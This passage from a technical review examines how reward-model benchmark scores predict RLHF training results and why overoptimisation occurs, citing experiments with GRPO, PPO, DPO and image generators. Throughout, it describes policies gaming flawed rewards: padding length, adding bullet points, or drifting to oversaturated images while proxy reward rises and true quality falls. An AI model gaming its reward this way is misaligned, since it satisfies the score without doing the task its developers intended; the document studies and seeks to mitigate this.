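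Wang and colleagues also compared reward models of four sizes by training the same policy with each. All four were trained on the same kind of preference data and scored between 92.0 and 95.2 on the original RewardBench.

| Reward model size | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 92.0 |
| 14 billion | 93.2 |
| 32 billion | 93.6 |
| 72 billion | 95.2 |

Training with the largest reward model gave the best results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, after a correction for style. Accuracy on a mathematics competition was also about 3% higher than with the smallest reward model. With the smallest, the policy raised its reward mainly by writing longer responses. The researchers say that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produced poor policies, but that the highest-scoring model did not always produce the best one. They suspect that differences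 between scores above 90 matter less than how easily a policy can exploit the reward model.

The training settings also mattered more with the weak reward model. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the best checkpoint before collapse came at step 350. Averaging the loss over whole responses instead of individual tokens moved it to step 550, and also limiting extreme rewards moved it to step 950. The final Arena-Hard score rose from 46.6 to 50.8. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without either change. A ranking of reward models can therefore change with the training settings, which no benchmark score reflects.

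Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a starker contrast in *R-Align*. They used each of two language models to supervise the training of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Both models write out their reasoning before choosing the better of two responses, but Qwen3-14B is a general model used as a judge, while RRM-32B was trained specifically for judging.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
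| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE human preferences | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct choices with unsound reasons on HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Policy quality during training | kept improving | collapsed |

The reward rose steadily in both runs. To find the cause of the difference, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's reasons with reference reasons, most of which Gemini had written. RRM-32B more often made the right choice for a poor reason, such as preferring a kind reply because it had bullet points, which can teach a policy to add bullet points without becoming kinder.

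The researchers then counted a judgement as correct only if both the choice and the reasons were right. This stricter measure correlated with policy quality at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. Much of the difference comes from a single run, the one with RRM-32B as the judge. The next table leaves out that run and gives the correlations for the other six judges, calculated from the published scores.

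| Benchmark | Ordinary accuracy | Choice and reasons both correct |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE human preferences | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Checking the reasons still helps, but ordinary accuracy now seems somewhat useful too. Its main failure was that it didn't predict the one collapse. A conventional reward model outputs only a number, so developers can't check its reasons this way.

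### Which ranking errors matter

Ranking accuracy weights every reversed pair equally. Shang and colleagues argue that an error's effect on policy-gradient training depends on how likely the response is and how its score compares with the policy's current average.

| Error | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| A bad response gets the highest score | harmful: the policy learns to write it |
| A common bad response gets a middling score | harmful: the policy can stall there |
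| A response gets a wrong score that is still below average | usually none, because the policy moves away from it anyway |
| A very rare response gets a wrong score | very little at first |
| A common mediocre response gets a low score | can help, by keeping the policy from settling on it |

The claim about rare responses holds only for a limited training time, so a rare error can still become important in a long run. The proof compares training on the proxy reward with training on the true reward, and shows that the two policies stay close if the wrongly scored responses start out rare enough. How rare they must be depends exponentially on training time. In a simple case with response features of length 1 and errors of at most 1, keeping the policies within 0.01 of each other for one unit of time requires an initial probability below about one in a million.

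Harm-aware accuracy turns part of this classification into a measurement. Suppose $y^{+}$ is the preferred response in a test pair and $y^{-}$ the other, and let $\bar V(x)$ be the average proxy score of ten responses that the policy writes to the same prompt. Ordinary accuracy counts the pair as correct if $r(x,y^{-}) < r(x,y^{+})$. Harm-aware accuracy counts it as correct if

$$r(x,y^{-}) < \max\{\,r(x,y^{+}),\; \bar V(x)\,\}.$$

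If the policy's average reward is 5, a reward model that gives the preferred response a 3 and the other a 4 is not penalized, because training makes both less likely. It is penalized if the scores are 4 and 6, because training then makes the preferred response less likely and the other more likely.

Harm-aware accuracy is too lenient when an excellent preferred response and the other response both score below average. The low score trains the policy to avoid the excellent response, but the metric doesn't count this as a mistake. A strong policy could even push $\bar V(x)$ above the scores of nearly all the test responses, and then almost any reward model would look accurate.

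Shang and colleagues tested the measure by training their four policies with each of the 13 reward models. The table gives rank correlations, calculated from the published results, between each measure and the gain in gold reward. The second column uses pairs from RewardBench 2, and the last two use pairs for the training prompts. The gold reward model labelled all the pairs.

| Policy and gold reward | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Accuracy on training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy on training prompts |
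|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ArmoRM | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, ArmoRM | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT, ArmoRM | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, ArmoRM | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Skywork | not reported | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Harm-aware accuracy helped predict the trained model's results for the two Llama policies but hardly helped for the others. For Qwen, it ranks the 13 reward models in the same order as ordinary accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B-Base has had no instruction training, so its responses probably score so low that few test responses fall below their average.

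The new measure had mixed results for choosing a reward model. Choosing by ordinary accuracy gave the same reward model for all four policies and missed 26%, 18%, 16% and 3% of the best available gain, in the order of the table. Choosing by harm-aware accuracy gave the best reward model for both Llama policies but missed 22% of the gain for OLMo. Weighting test pairs by how likely the policy was to write them did not consistently help.

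In the last row, where a Skywork model is the gold reward, ordinary accuracy correlates at about 0.8 with the gain, compared with −0.1 for the same policy under ArmoRM. This complicates the usual conclusion that accuracy predicts little. However, five of the 13 reward models compared come from the same Skywork series as the gold reward. Those five probably give high scores to the same kinds of responses as the gold reward, both in the test pairs and in policy training, which would raise the correlation. How well accuracy predicts the gain therefore depends partly on which model measures quality, and none of these gold rewards came from people.

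Shang and colleagues also tested the claim about middling scores on a task with checkable answers. They asked Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, half credit for meeting one could lead the policy to learn only the easy one. When only meeting both earned a reward, the policy learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest.

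### Explanations for the weak correlations

Low reward variance can't explain all the failures. Wang and colleagues used GRPO, which removes differences in spread by normalising rewards within each group, and RewardBench scores still did not reliably identify the best reward model. Low variance may matter more in the PPO and RLOO studies, but neither Malik and colleagues nor Shang and colleagues report the within-prompt variance of their reward models. The best evidence that low variance matters is from the Pythia runs by Razin and colleagues, where variance predicted early gains better than accuracy did.

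The best-of-16 results are evidence against the explanation that benchmarks predict training poorly because they test reward models on responses the policy did not write. Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with success at choosing among Tulu's own responses. The three reward models with a different lineage were the best at this task and still trained Tulu badly. Their problem must therefore lie in something that best-of-16 doesn't measure, such as the spacing of scores below the top one, or in responses that Tulu began to write only during training. A mismatch in prompts has more support as an explanation, since Shang and colleagues found that pairs from RewardBench 2 predicted gains less well than pairs for the training prompts.

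Reward model errors that a policy can exploit are the best explanation for the largest failures. These failures include the collapse with RRM-32B, the long responses under Nvidia's smallest reward model, and a case in Shang and colleagues' results. In that case, a small InternLM reward model ranked 82.8% of test pairs correctly, which put it in the middle of the 13 reward models. After training with it, Llama-3.2-1B won only 0.9% of comparisons with the same model before training. Yet this reward model gave OLMo the largest gold gain of any reward model, so a score that ignores the policy cannot predict both results.

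Among reward models that avoid collapse, the differences in training results may be too small to predict. For Llama-3.2-3B, nine of the 13 gold gains lie between 0.268 and 0.290, and repeated runs with the same reward model typically had a standard deviation of about 0.01. In the RewardBench 2 study, the correlation with PPO results is 0.88 for the 12 matched reward models and −0.26 for the nine good ones. If the relation were a straight line, restricting the range to the good reward models would lower the correlation only to about 0.5. Accuracy may therefore stop mattering beyond a certain level, although nine runs can't establish this.

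Most studies also train too few policies to measure a correlation well. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares six reward models and reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between its benchmark and PPO results. A random ranking of six models would do at least as well about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues defend the result by noting that each accuracy score is based on roughly a thousand test pairs, which makes the six scores precise but gives little evidence of how a seventh reward model would perform. To distinguish a true correlation of 0.4 from zero, a study typically needs about 25 or more reward models, each with its own training run.

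### What to measure before training

A developer can learn more from the policy's own responses to the training prompts than from benchmark scores. For example, the policy could write eight responses to each of 200 prompts, and the reward model and a more trusted judge could each score all 1,600. The within-prompt correlation between the two sets of scores would have a standard error of about 0.03. Random error in the judge's scores would lower the correlation, so it helps to have the judge score some responses twice to estimate that error.

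The spread of the reward model's scores is worth recording separately, both on average and for each prompt, because a higher learning rate can make up for a spread that is small on every prompt but not for near-ties on only some prompts. Sampling from the policy also gives common responses more weight than rare ones, so no correction like harm-aware accuracy is needed.

The average correlation can hide a few dangerous errors, so the developer should read the highest-scoring responses, especially those that the trusted judge rates poorly. It also helps to check whether, among responses to the same prompt, the difference between the two scores rises with length, formatting or confident wording. The covariance forecasts described earlier predicted changes in such features well, although their early ranking of reward model edits by gold reward did not last.

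No sample from the untrained policy can rule out a collapse. If one in a thousand of the policy's outputs is an exploitable kind of response, a sample of 1,600 will contain none about 20% of the time. A developer who repeats the measurements on responses from later checkpoints may notice such responses as they become common.

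## Overoptimisation when the within-prompt signal is weak

When the within-prompt signal is weak, the policy has to move further for the same improvement, because much of its movement goes into fitting the reward model's errors instead of raising quality. This alone doesn't make the policy worse. Quality falls only if those errors start to favour worse responses as the policy moves. A weak signal makes that more likely, because smaller errors can then outweigh the reward differences that reflect quality.

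*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as a regime in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. Looser definitions also include training in which the true reward stops improving. The difference matters here because a weak signal easily explains why the true reward would stop improving, but not why it would decline.

### Gold reward rises and then falls

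*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of overoptimisation in language models. Human labels would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. This gold model labelled 100,000 response pairs, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

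The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fit the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The fitted constant $a$ describes the early gains and $b$ the later losses. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and loses the whole gain at four times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and loses the whole gain at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, a KL divergence of about 6, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$, a KL divergence of about 10.

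Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so gold reward peaked higher. In the reinforcement learning runs, $a$ hardly depended on reward model size. More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, because with fewer, the proxies ranked pairs little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

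These experiments changed the within-prompt signal along with other properties of the reward model. A reward model's loss on held-out pairs measures how well it separates responses to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models with equal loss would be equally robust, whatever their size and training data, but they describe their evidence for this as weak. Using a larger model or more data also changes which errors a reward model makes, so it isn't possible to tell from the curves whether the weaker signal or the different errors caused the earlier decline.

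### The same pattern in DPO

DPO overoptimises too, although it has no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of the KL constraint. SLiC is a related method whose loss stops widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses once that gap reaches a fixed margin. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

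For all three methods, win rates rose then fell as KL divergence increased. With a weak KL constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, and IPO was the least prone to overoptimisation. The reinforcement learning curve from the earlier study fits these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fits about as well.

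Separating the training pairs better didn't prevent the decline. Within each model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between win rate and how often the implicit reward ranked pairs correctly. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) measured the gap in log-likelihood between better and worse responses in models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Very large gaps often coincided with lower win probability, especially for DPO and IPO after 1,000 steps.

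This fits the earlier result that a single label per pair can push the implicit margin far beyond the true reward gap. A wide implicit margin reflects how hard the policy has trained on a pair rather than how much better the winner is. The DPO studies therefore show that large implicit margins don't prevent overoptimisation, but they don't test the case where the true reward gaps are small.

### Noise that averages out and error that the policy can learn

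The earlier model of noisy scores was $r = f + \varepsilon$, where quality $f$ and an independent error $\varepsilon$ have within-prompt standard deviations $\sigma_f$ and $\tau$. If the error is redrawn each time a response is scored, training needs more samples, ten times as many when $\sigma_f = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.3$. Without group normalisation, this noise doesn't change which policy is best.

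A trained reward model's errors are fixed, so the policy can learn to produce responses with favourable ones. Assume that quality and error are normally distributed under the reference policy. The exact solution of the KL-regularised objective multiplies each response's probability by

$$e^{(f+\varepsilon)/\beta} = e^{f/\beta}\,e^{\varepsilon/\beta}.$$

Because the factor splits in two, quality and error stay independent, and each remains normal with a shifted mean. Average quality rises by $\sigma_f^2/\beta$ and the average error by $\tau^2/\beta$. The real share of the proxy's gain is therefore

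$$\frac{\text{gain in quality}}{\text{gain in proxy reward}} = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2+\tau^2}.$$

If quality has a standard deviation of $\sigma_f = 0.1$ and the proxy's fixed error has a standard deviation of $\tau = 0.3$, quality accounts for $0.01/0.10$, or 10%, of the variance in the proxy reward. The KL divergence is $(\sigma_f^2+\tau^2)/2\beta^2$, so raising quality by one standard deviation requires a KL divergence of 5, ten times the 0.5 required with a perfect proxy. Because the error is fixed, more sampling does not reduce the KL divergence required.

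Gao and colleagues derive the same share for the expected quality of a response with a given proxy score. They conclude that gold reward would always rise with proxy reward if this were the only kind of error. But their gold reward curves fall, so something else must have caused the decline.

A policy can't learn to exploit every fixed error in a reward model. Suppose the errors are unrelated from one text to the next, so that changing a single word gives an entirely new error. A policy with far fewer parameters than possible responses can't learn these errors one by one, and it rarely samples the same long response twice, so in training they act much like fresh noise. They still fully affect best-of-n sampling, which picks the response with the highest score, error included. The dangerous errors in training are those that correlate with features the policy can easily produce more of, such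 as length or confident wording.

### What makes quality fall

Weakening the KL penalty slightly changes expected quality in proportion to the covariance between quality and proxy reward under the current policy. With $r = f + \varepsilon$ and a correlation of $c$ between quality and error, this covariance is $\sigma_f^2 + c\,\sigma_f\,\tau$. Quality falls when

$$c < -\frac{\sigma_f}{\tau}.$$

If the useful differences are larger than the errors, this can't happen, because a correlation is never below −1. With $\sigma_f = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.3$, a correlation of −0.34 is enough. A weak signal therefore makes a decline possible but doesn't cause one on its own. Training can weaken the signal enough to make a decline possible, because responses tend to become more alike in quality as the policy improves, while the reward model's errors on them need not shrink.

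A small model shows how the peak moves. Each response has two independent features with a standard normal distribution under the reference policy. The first, $u$, is useful, and the second, $w$, might be unusual formatting. The proxy reward gives a share $p$ of its variance to the useful feature:

$$r = \sqrt{p}\;u + \sqrt{1-p}\;w.$$

Let true quality be $u - k w^2$, so that ordinary amounts of $w$ do little harm and extreme amounts do a lot. The gain in quality from the exact solution is then

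$$d\,\big(\sqrt{2p} - 2k(1-p)\,d\big),$$

which has exactly the form of the best-of-n curve above. Now suppose instead that overdoing the useful feature does the harm, so that quality is $u - k u^2$. The table compares the two cases for $k = 0.1$.

| Useful share $p$ of proxy variance | Harm from $w$: KL at the peak | Harm from $w$: highest gain | Harm from $u$: KL at the peak | Harm from $u$: highest gain |
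|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 2.5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 5.6 | 0.83 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.28 | 125 | 2.5 |

A weaker signal makes the peak in true reward come much earlier and lower if the reward model's error itself leads to bad responses. It only delays the peak if the harm comes from overdoing a feature that is good in moderation, because most of the policy's change is then in an irrelevant feature. A developer can't tell from the signal's strength which case applies.

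Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reaches a similar conclusion for optimisation in general. The effect of optimising an imperfect proxy depends on how its errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours. For instance, adding a constant to every true reward makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking correct. Imperfect proxies therefore don't all produce the same curve, and moving further from the starting policy doesn't necessarily worsen exploitation.

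### Errors among the best responses

Strong optimisation concentrates probability on the responses with the highest proxy scores, so errors there matter most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, prove a clean version of this. They assume that true quality is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference policy and that the proxy reorders the responses without changing the overall distribution of scores. The KL divergence then depends only on $\beta$, and expected quality, which here equals the win rate against the reference policy, is

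$$\frac{\int_0^1 f^{-1}(t)\,e^{t/\beta}\,dt}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)},$$

where $f$ turns true quality into a proxy score and $f^{-1}(t)$ is the true quality of a response with score $t$.

For example, one faulty proxy ranks the worse half of the responses backwards, and another ranks the better half backwards. Both give the same spread of scores, order 75% of pairs correctly, and have a within-prompt correlation of 0.75 under the reference policy. The next table gives the expected quality calculated from the formula.

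| $\beta$ | KL divergence | Perfect proxy | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

Training on the first faulty proxy ends up working as well as training on a perfect one. Training on the second produces a classic overoptimisation curve and eventually loses nearly all of its gains. The two proxies have the same reward variance, ranking accuracy and within-prompt correlation, so these measures can't distinguish them before training.

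Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on text with rubric rewards. Two very good responses often meet the same criteria and tie, so they used GPT-4.1 to compare strong responses and add criteria that would separate them. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on the original and the refined rubrics. GPT-4.1 also judged the results, so its preferences shaped both the reward and the test.

| Rubric | Accuracy on strong responses | Accuracy on weak responses | Win rate on health questions |
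|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| Refined with one pair of good responses | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| Refined with one pair of very good responses | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Refined with four such pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Refined with four more varied pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

In longer runs on health and finance questions, policies trained with the original rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly, while those trained with the most refined rubrics declined only late in training.

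This is some of the best evidence from text that a stronger signal among good responses delays overoptimisation. However, the accuracy figures can fall below 50% because they count ties as wrong, so part of the improvement may come from breaking ties rather than correcting reversed rankings. The new criteria also changed what the reward measured. The most varied pairs produced the best policies despite slightly lower accuracy on strong responses, so that accuracy doesn't fully explain the results.

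Rare but very large errors are a more extreme version of the same problem. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more true quality than the starting model. When errors are light-tailed, as normal errors are, true quality can rise without limit as the KL penalty is weakened.

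The reason is that a policy can exploit extreme errors with little KL divergence when the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose that a response's error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. A policy can raise its average proxy reward by more than 1 by producing responses with errors above $t$ a fraction $1/t$ of the time. This requires a KL divergence of 0.37 for $t = 10$, but only 0.013 for $t = 1{,}000$. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, the same increase requires at least 0.5. A KL penalty is therefore a poor defence against heavy-tailed errors, because the policy can get the same increase in reward with less KL divergence by favouring larger errors.

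Kwa and colleagues searched real reward models for extreme scores and found tails consistent with light-tailed error. This is reassuring about this particular failure, but light tails don't rule out systematic errors among good responses, as the reversed ordering in the better half shows.

### Clustered scores in image generation

The most direct experiment on closely spaced rewards comes from image generation. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with GRPO, using eight images per prompt. Common reward models gave nearly equal scores to images in the same group, and group normalisation enlarged the small gaps. With HPSv2 as the reward model, the score kept rising, but the images became badly oversaturated from about step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted more slowly towards an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2's scores varied less within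 groups, and the researchers attribute its earlier collapse to this.

Their remedy, Pref-GRPO, uses a pairwise reward model to compare every pair of images in a group, then takes each image's win rate as its reward. The researchers also ran a control that computed win rates from UnifiedReward's ordinary scores. UniGenBench and GenEval, the two benchmarks in the table, test how well images follow their prompts.

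| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from pairwise comparisons | 69.46 | 70.53 |
| The same, with 10% of comparisons flipped | 67.92 | 70.12 |

The control also reduced the drift towards dark images, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that relative comparison is the key to stability. But on UniGenBench, the control accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points that Pref-GRPO gained over UnifiedReward's scores. Most of the gain came from the pairwise reward model, which presumably judged the images better.

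The control also casts doubt on the explanation that enlarged gaps cause the failure. Win rates vary more than the original scores, but GRPO also divides them by their standard deviation. If no two of the eight images tie, the advantages always run from −1.53 to 1.53, even if the scores differ only in the fourth decimal place, so near-ties still cause full-sized updates. Win rates may instead have helped by limiting the influence of outliers, since a single image that scores far above seven similar ones would get an advantage of 2.65 from its raw score.

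HPSv2 and UnifiedReward differ in much more than score spread, so comparing them can't establish that low spread caused the earlier collapse. The natural test would keep HPSv2 and omit the division by the standard deviation. Measuring gold reward might not have revealed the problem, because three independent image scorers, including PickScore and an aesthetics model, rated the model trained on HPSv2 slightly higher than the original.

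The image results make it plausible that GRPO can turn small scoring errors into overoptimisation, but they don't show how common this is in language models. The algebra of group normalisation is the same for text, and removing the division helped when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on a learned reward. But Wang and colleagues started all eight images for a prompt from the same initial noise, which probably made them unusually alike. Independently sampled text responses often differ more, at least early in training. Landesberg's tests of pairwise judging on text gave mixed results.

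### Overoptimisation without group normalisation

Overoptimisation also occurs when the training algorithm doesn't enlarge the reward differences within a prompt. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained language models with Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In their summarisation runs with Pythia 1B, gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then collapsed, while proxy reward kept rising. The reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50% over the same period.

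So a weak within-prompt signal can result from optimisation as well as cause problems. A reward model that separates the starting policy's responses well may hardly separate those of the trained policy. Training can also lower quality when the reward model's accuracy is near 50%, because the covariance that drives training gives more weight to large score differences. If the reward model correctly orders the pairs with small score differences but misorders those with large ones, quality falls even though half the pairs are in the correct order.

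Ono and colleagues try to reduce the influence of unreliable advantages. Most reward models compute a score as a weighted sum of features from the network's last layer. Let $A_j$ be a response's advantage, $h_j$ its features and $\bar h$ the average features of its group. The smallest change in the weights that would reverse the sign of the advantage has size

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}.$$

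SignCert-PO multiplies each response's advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, but their features lie at distances of 1 and 5 from the group's average. Dividing advantage by distance gives $\Delta_j$ values of 0.5 and 0.1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the first response keeps 60% of its advantage, and the second has its advantage reversed. The method sets $\epsilon$ from the distribution of $\Delta_j$ in each batch, so compressing all scores by the same factor leaves the multipliers unchanged. It discounts small advantages only when the responses' features differ a lot.

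The table gives win rates in percent against reference responses, as judged by a gold model. AlpacaFarm is a set of general instructions.

| Task and policy | Before training | Dr.GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
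| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 |

On AlpacaFarm, Dr.GRPO left both policies worse than before training, and SignCert-PO avoided this. The benefit was largest when the reward model was trained on little preference data. For Pythia 1B, even stopping Dr.GRPO at its peak would have given a lower gold reward than SignCert-PO. But SignCert-PO still needed the KL penalty, and gold reward collapsed under both methods when the penalty was very weak ($\beta = 0.001$). Ono and colleagues used the gold model's win rates to choose the settings for every method, which a developer without a gold model couldn't do.

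A more basic limit is that the method detects only fragile advantages, so it misses systematic biases. If a reward model consistently gives much higher scores to confident answers, no small change in its weights will reverse those advantages. Ensembles, which combine several reward models and penalise disagreement, have the same weakness when all their members share a bias. With Pythia 1B, an ensemble of three won only 6.1% of comparisons in this study.

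Collecting new preference data during training addresses the bias more directly. Gao and colleagues extend their formula to a developer who retrains the reward model $k$ times at even intervals. They find that retraining adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold reward, assuming that $a$ and $b$ stay the same each time. This offsets the later losses but leaves $a$ unchanged, so it doesn't recover the KL divergence wasted on independent error.

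### Does low reward variance protect the policy?

Low reward variance could protect a policy by keeping it close to its starting point. Gao and colleagues' experiments with the KL penalty give some support for this. When they varied its strength, gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Compressed scores at a fixed $\beta$ should have much the same effect. In the experiments on reward model edits, giving all rewards the same initial spread also reduced the growth in response length.

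*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* compares a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on majority votes with one trained on the share of annotators who preferred each response. The vote-share model had smaller score gaps because disagreement among annotators shrinks them. As described earlier, the majority-vote model was one of two reward models whose PPO runs soon lost gold reward. The study reports no such loss for the vote-share model, although that model was less accurate on RewardBench (71.7% compared with 75.9%).

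The smaller gaps may have protected the policy just by slowing its training. But vote shares also contain information that is lost in majority votes, so the second model may have made fewer confident mistakes on disputed pairs. Comparing gold reward at equal KL divergence would help separate these explanations, because slower training alone wouldn't change the gold reward at a given KL.

Low within-prompt reward variance makes training more vulnerable to reward error when the useful differences shrink but the errors don't. Each unit of KL divergence then improves quality less, and a weaker negative correlation between the errors and true quality is enough to make quality decline. The only protection small reward differences offer is that they produce small updates. Group normalisation removes this protection by rescaling the differences, while RLOO keeps it until the developer raises the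 learning rate to compensate for slow progress.

Which view applies depends on whether the reward model's errors shrink along with the reward differences, and reward variance alone isn't enough to tell. Slow training also only delays the harm from overoptimisation, and it gives up the real gains that come before true reward peaks.

None of these studies varied the within-prompt signal alone and tracked gold reward to its peak. Gao and colleagues changed the size and training data of the reward model, Zhang and colleagues changed the criteria, and Wang and colleagues changed the reward model or the form of the reward. Razin and colleagues came closest to isolating the signal by compressing a gold reward on half the prompts, but their proxy was perfectly accurate, so it couldn't show overoptimisation.

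An experiment could build the proxy from a gold reward plus a known, learnable error, such as a bonus for length. One set of runs would shrink only the gold part within each prompt, and another would shrink the whole proxy. Comparing gold reward at equal KL divergence would separate the effect of a weak signal from that of a small reward scale, and repeating the runs with GRPO and RLOO would measure the effect of group normalisation. The runs would have to continue well past the peak in gold reward, because in the study of reward model edits, the early ranking by the gap between proxy and gold reward had reversed by step 200.
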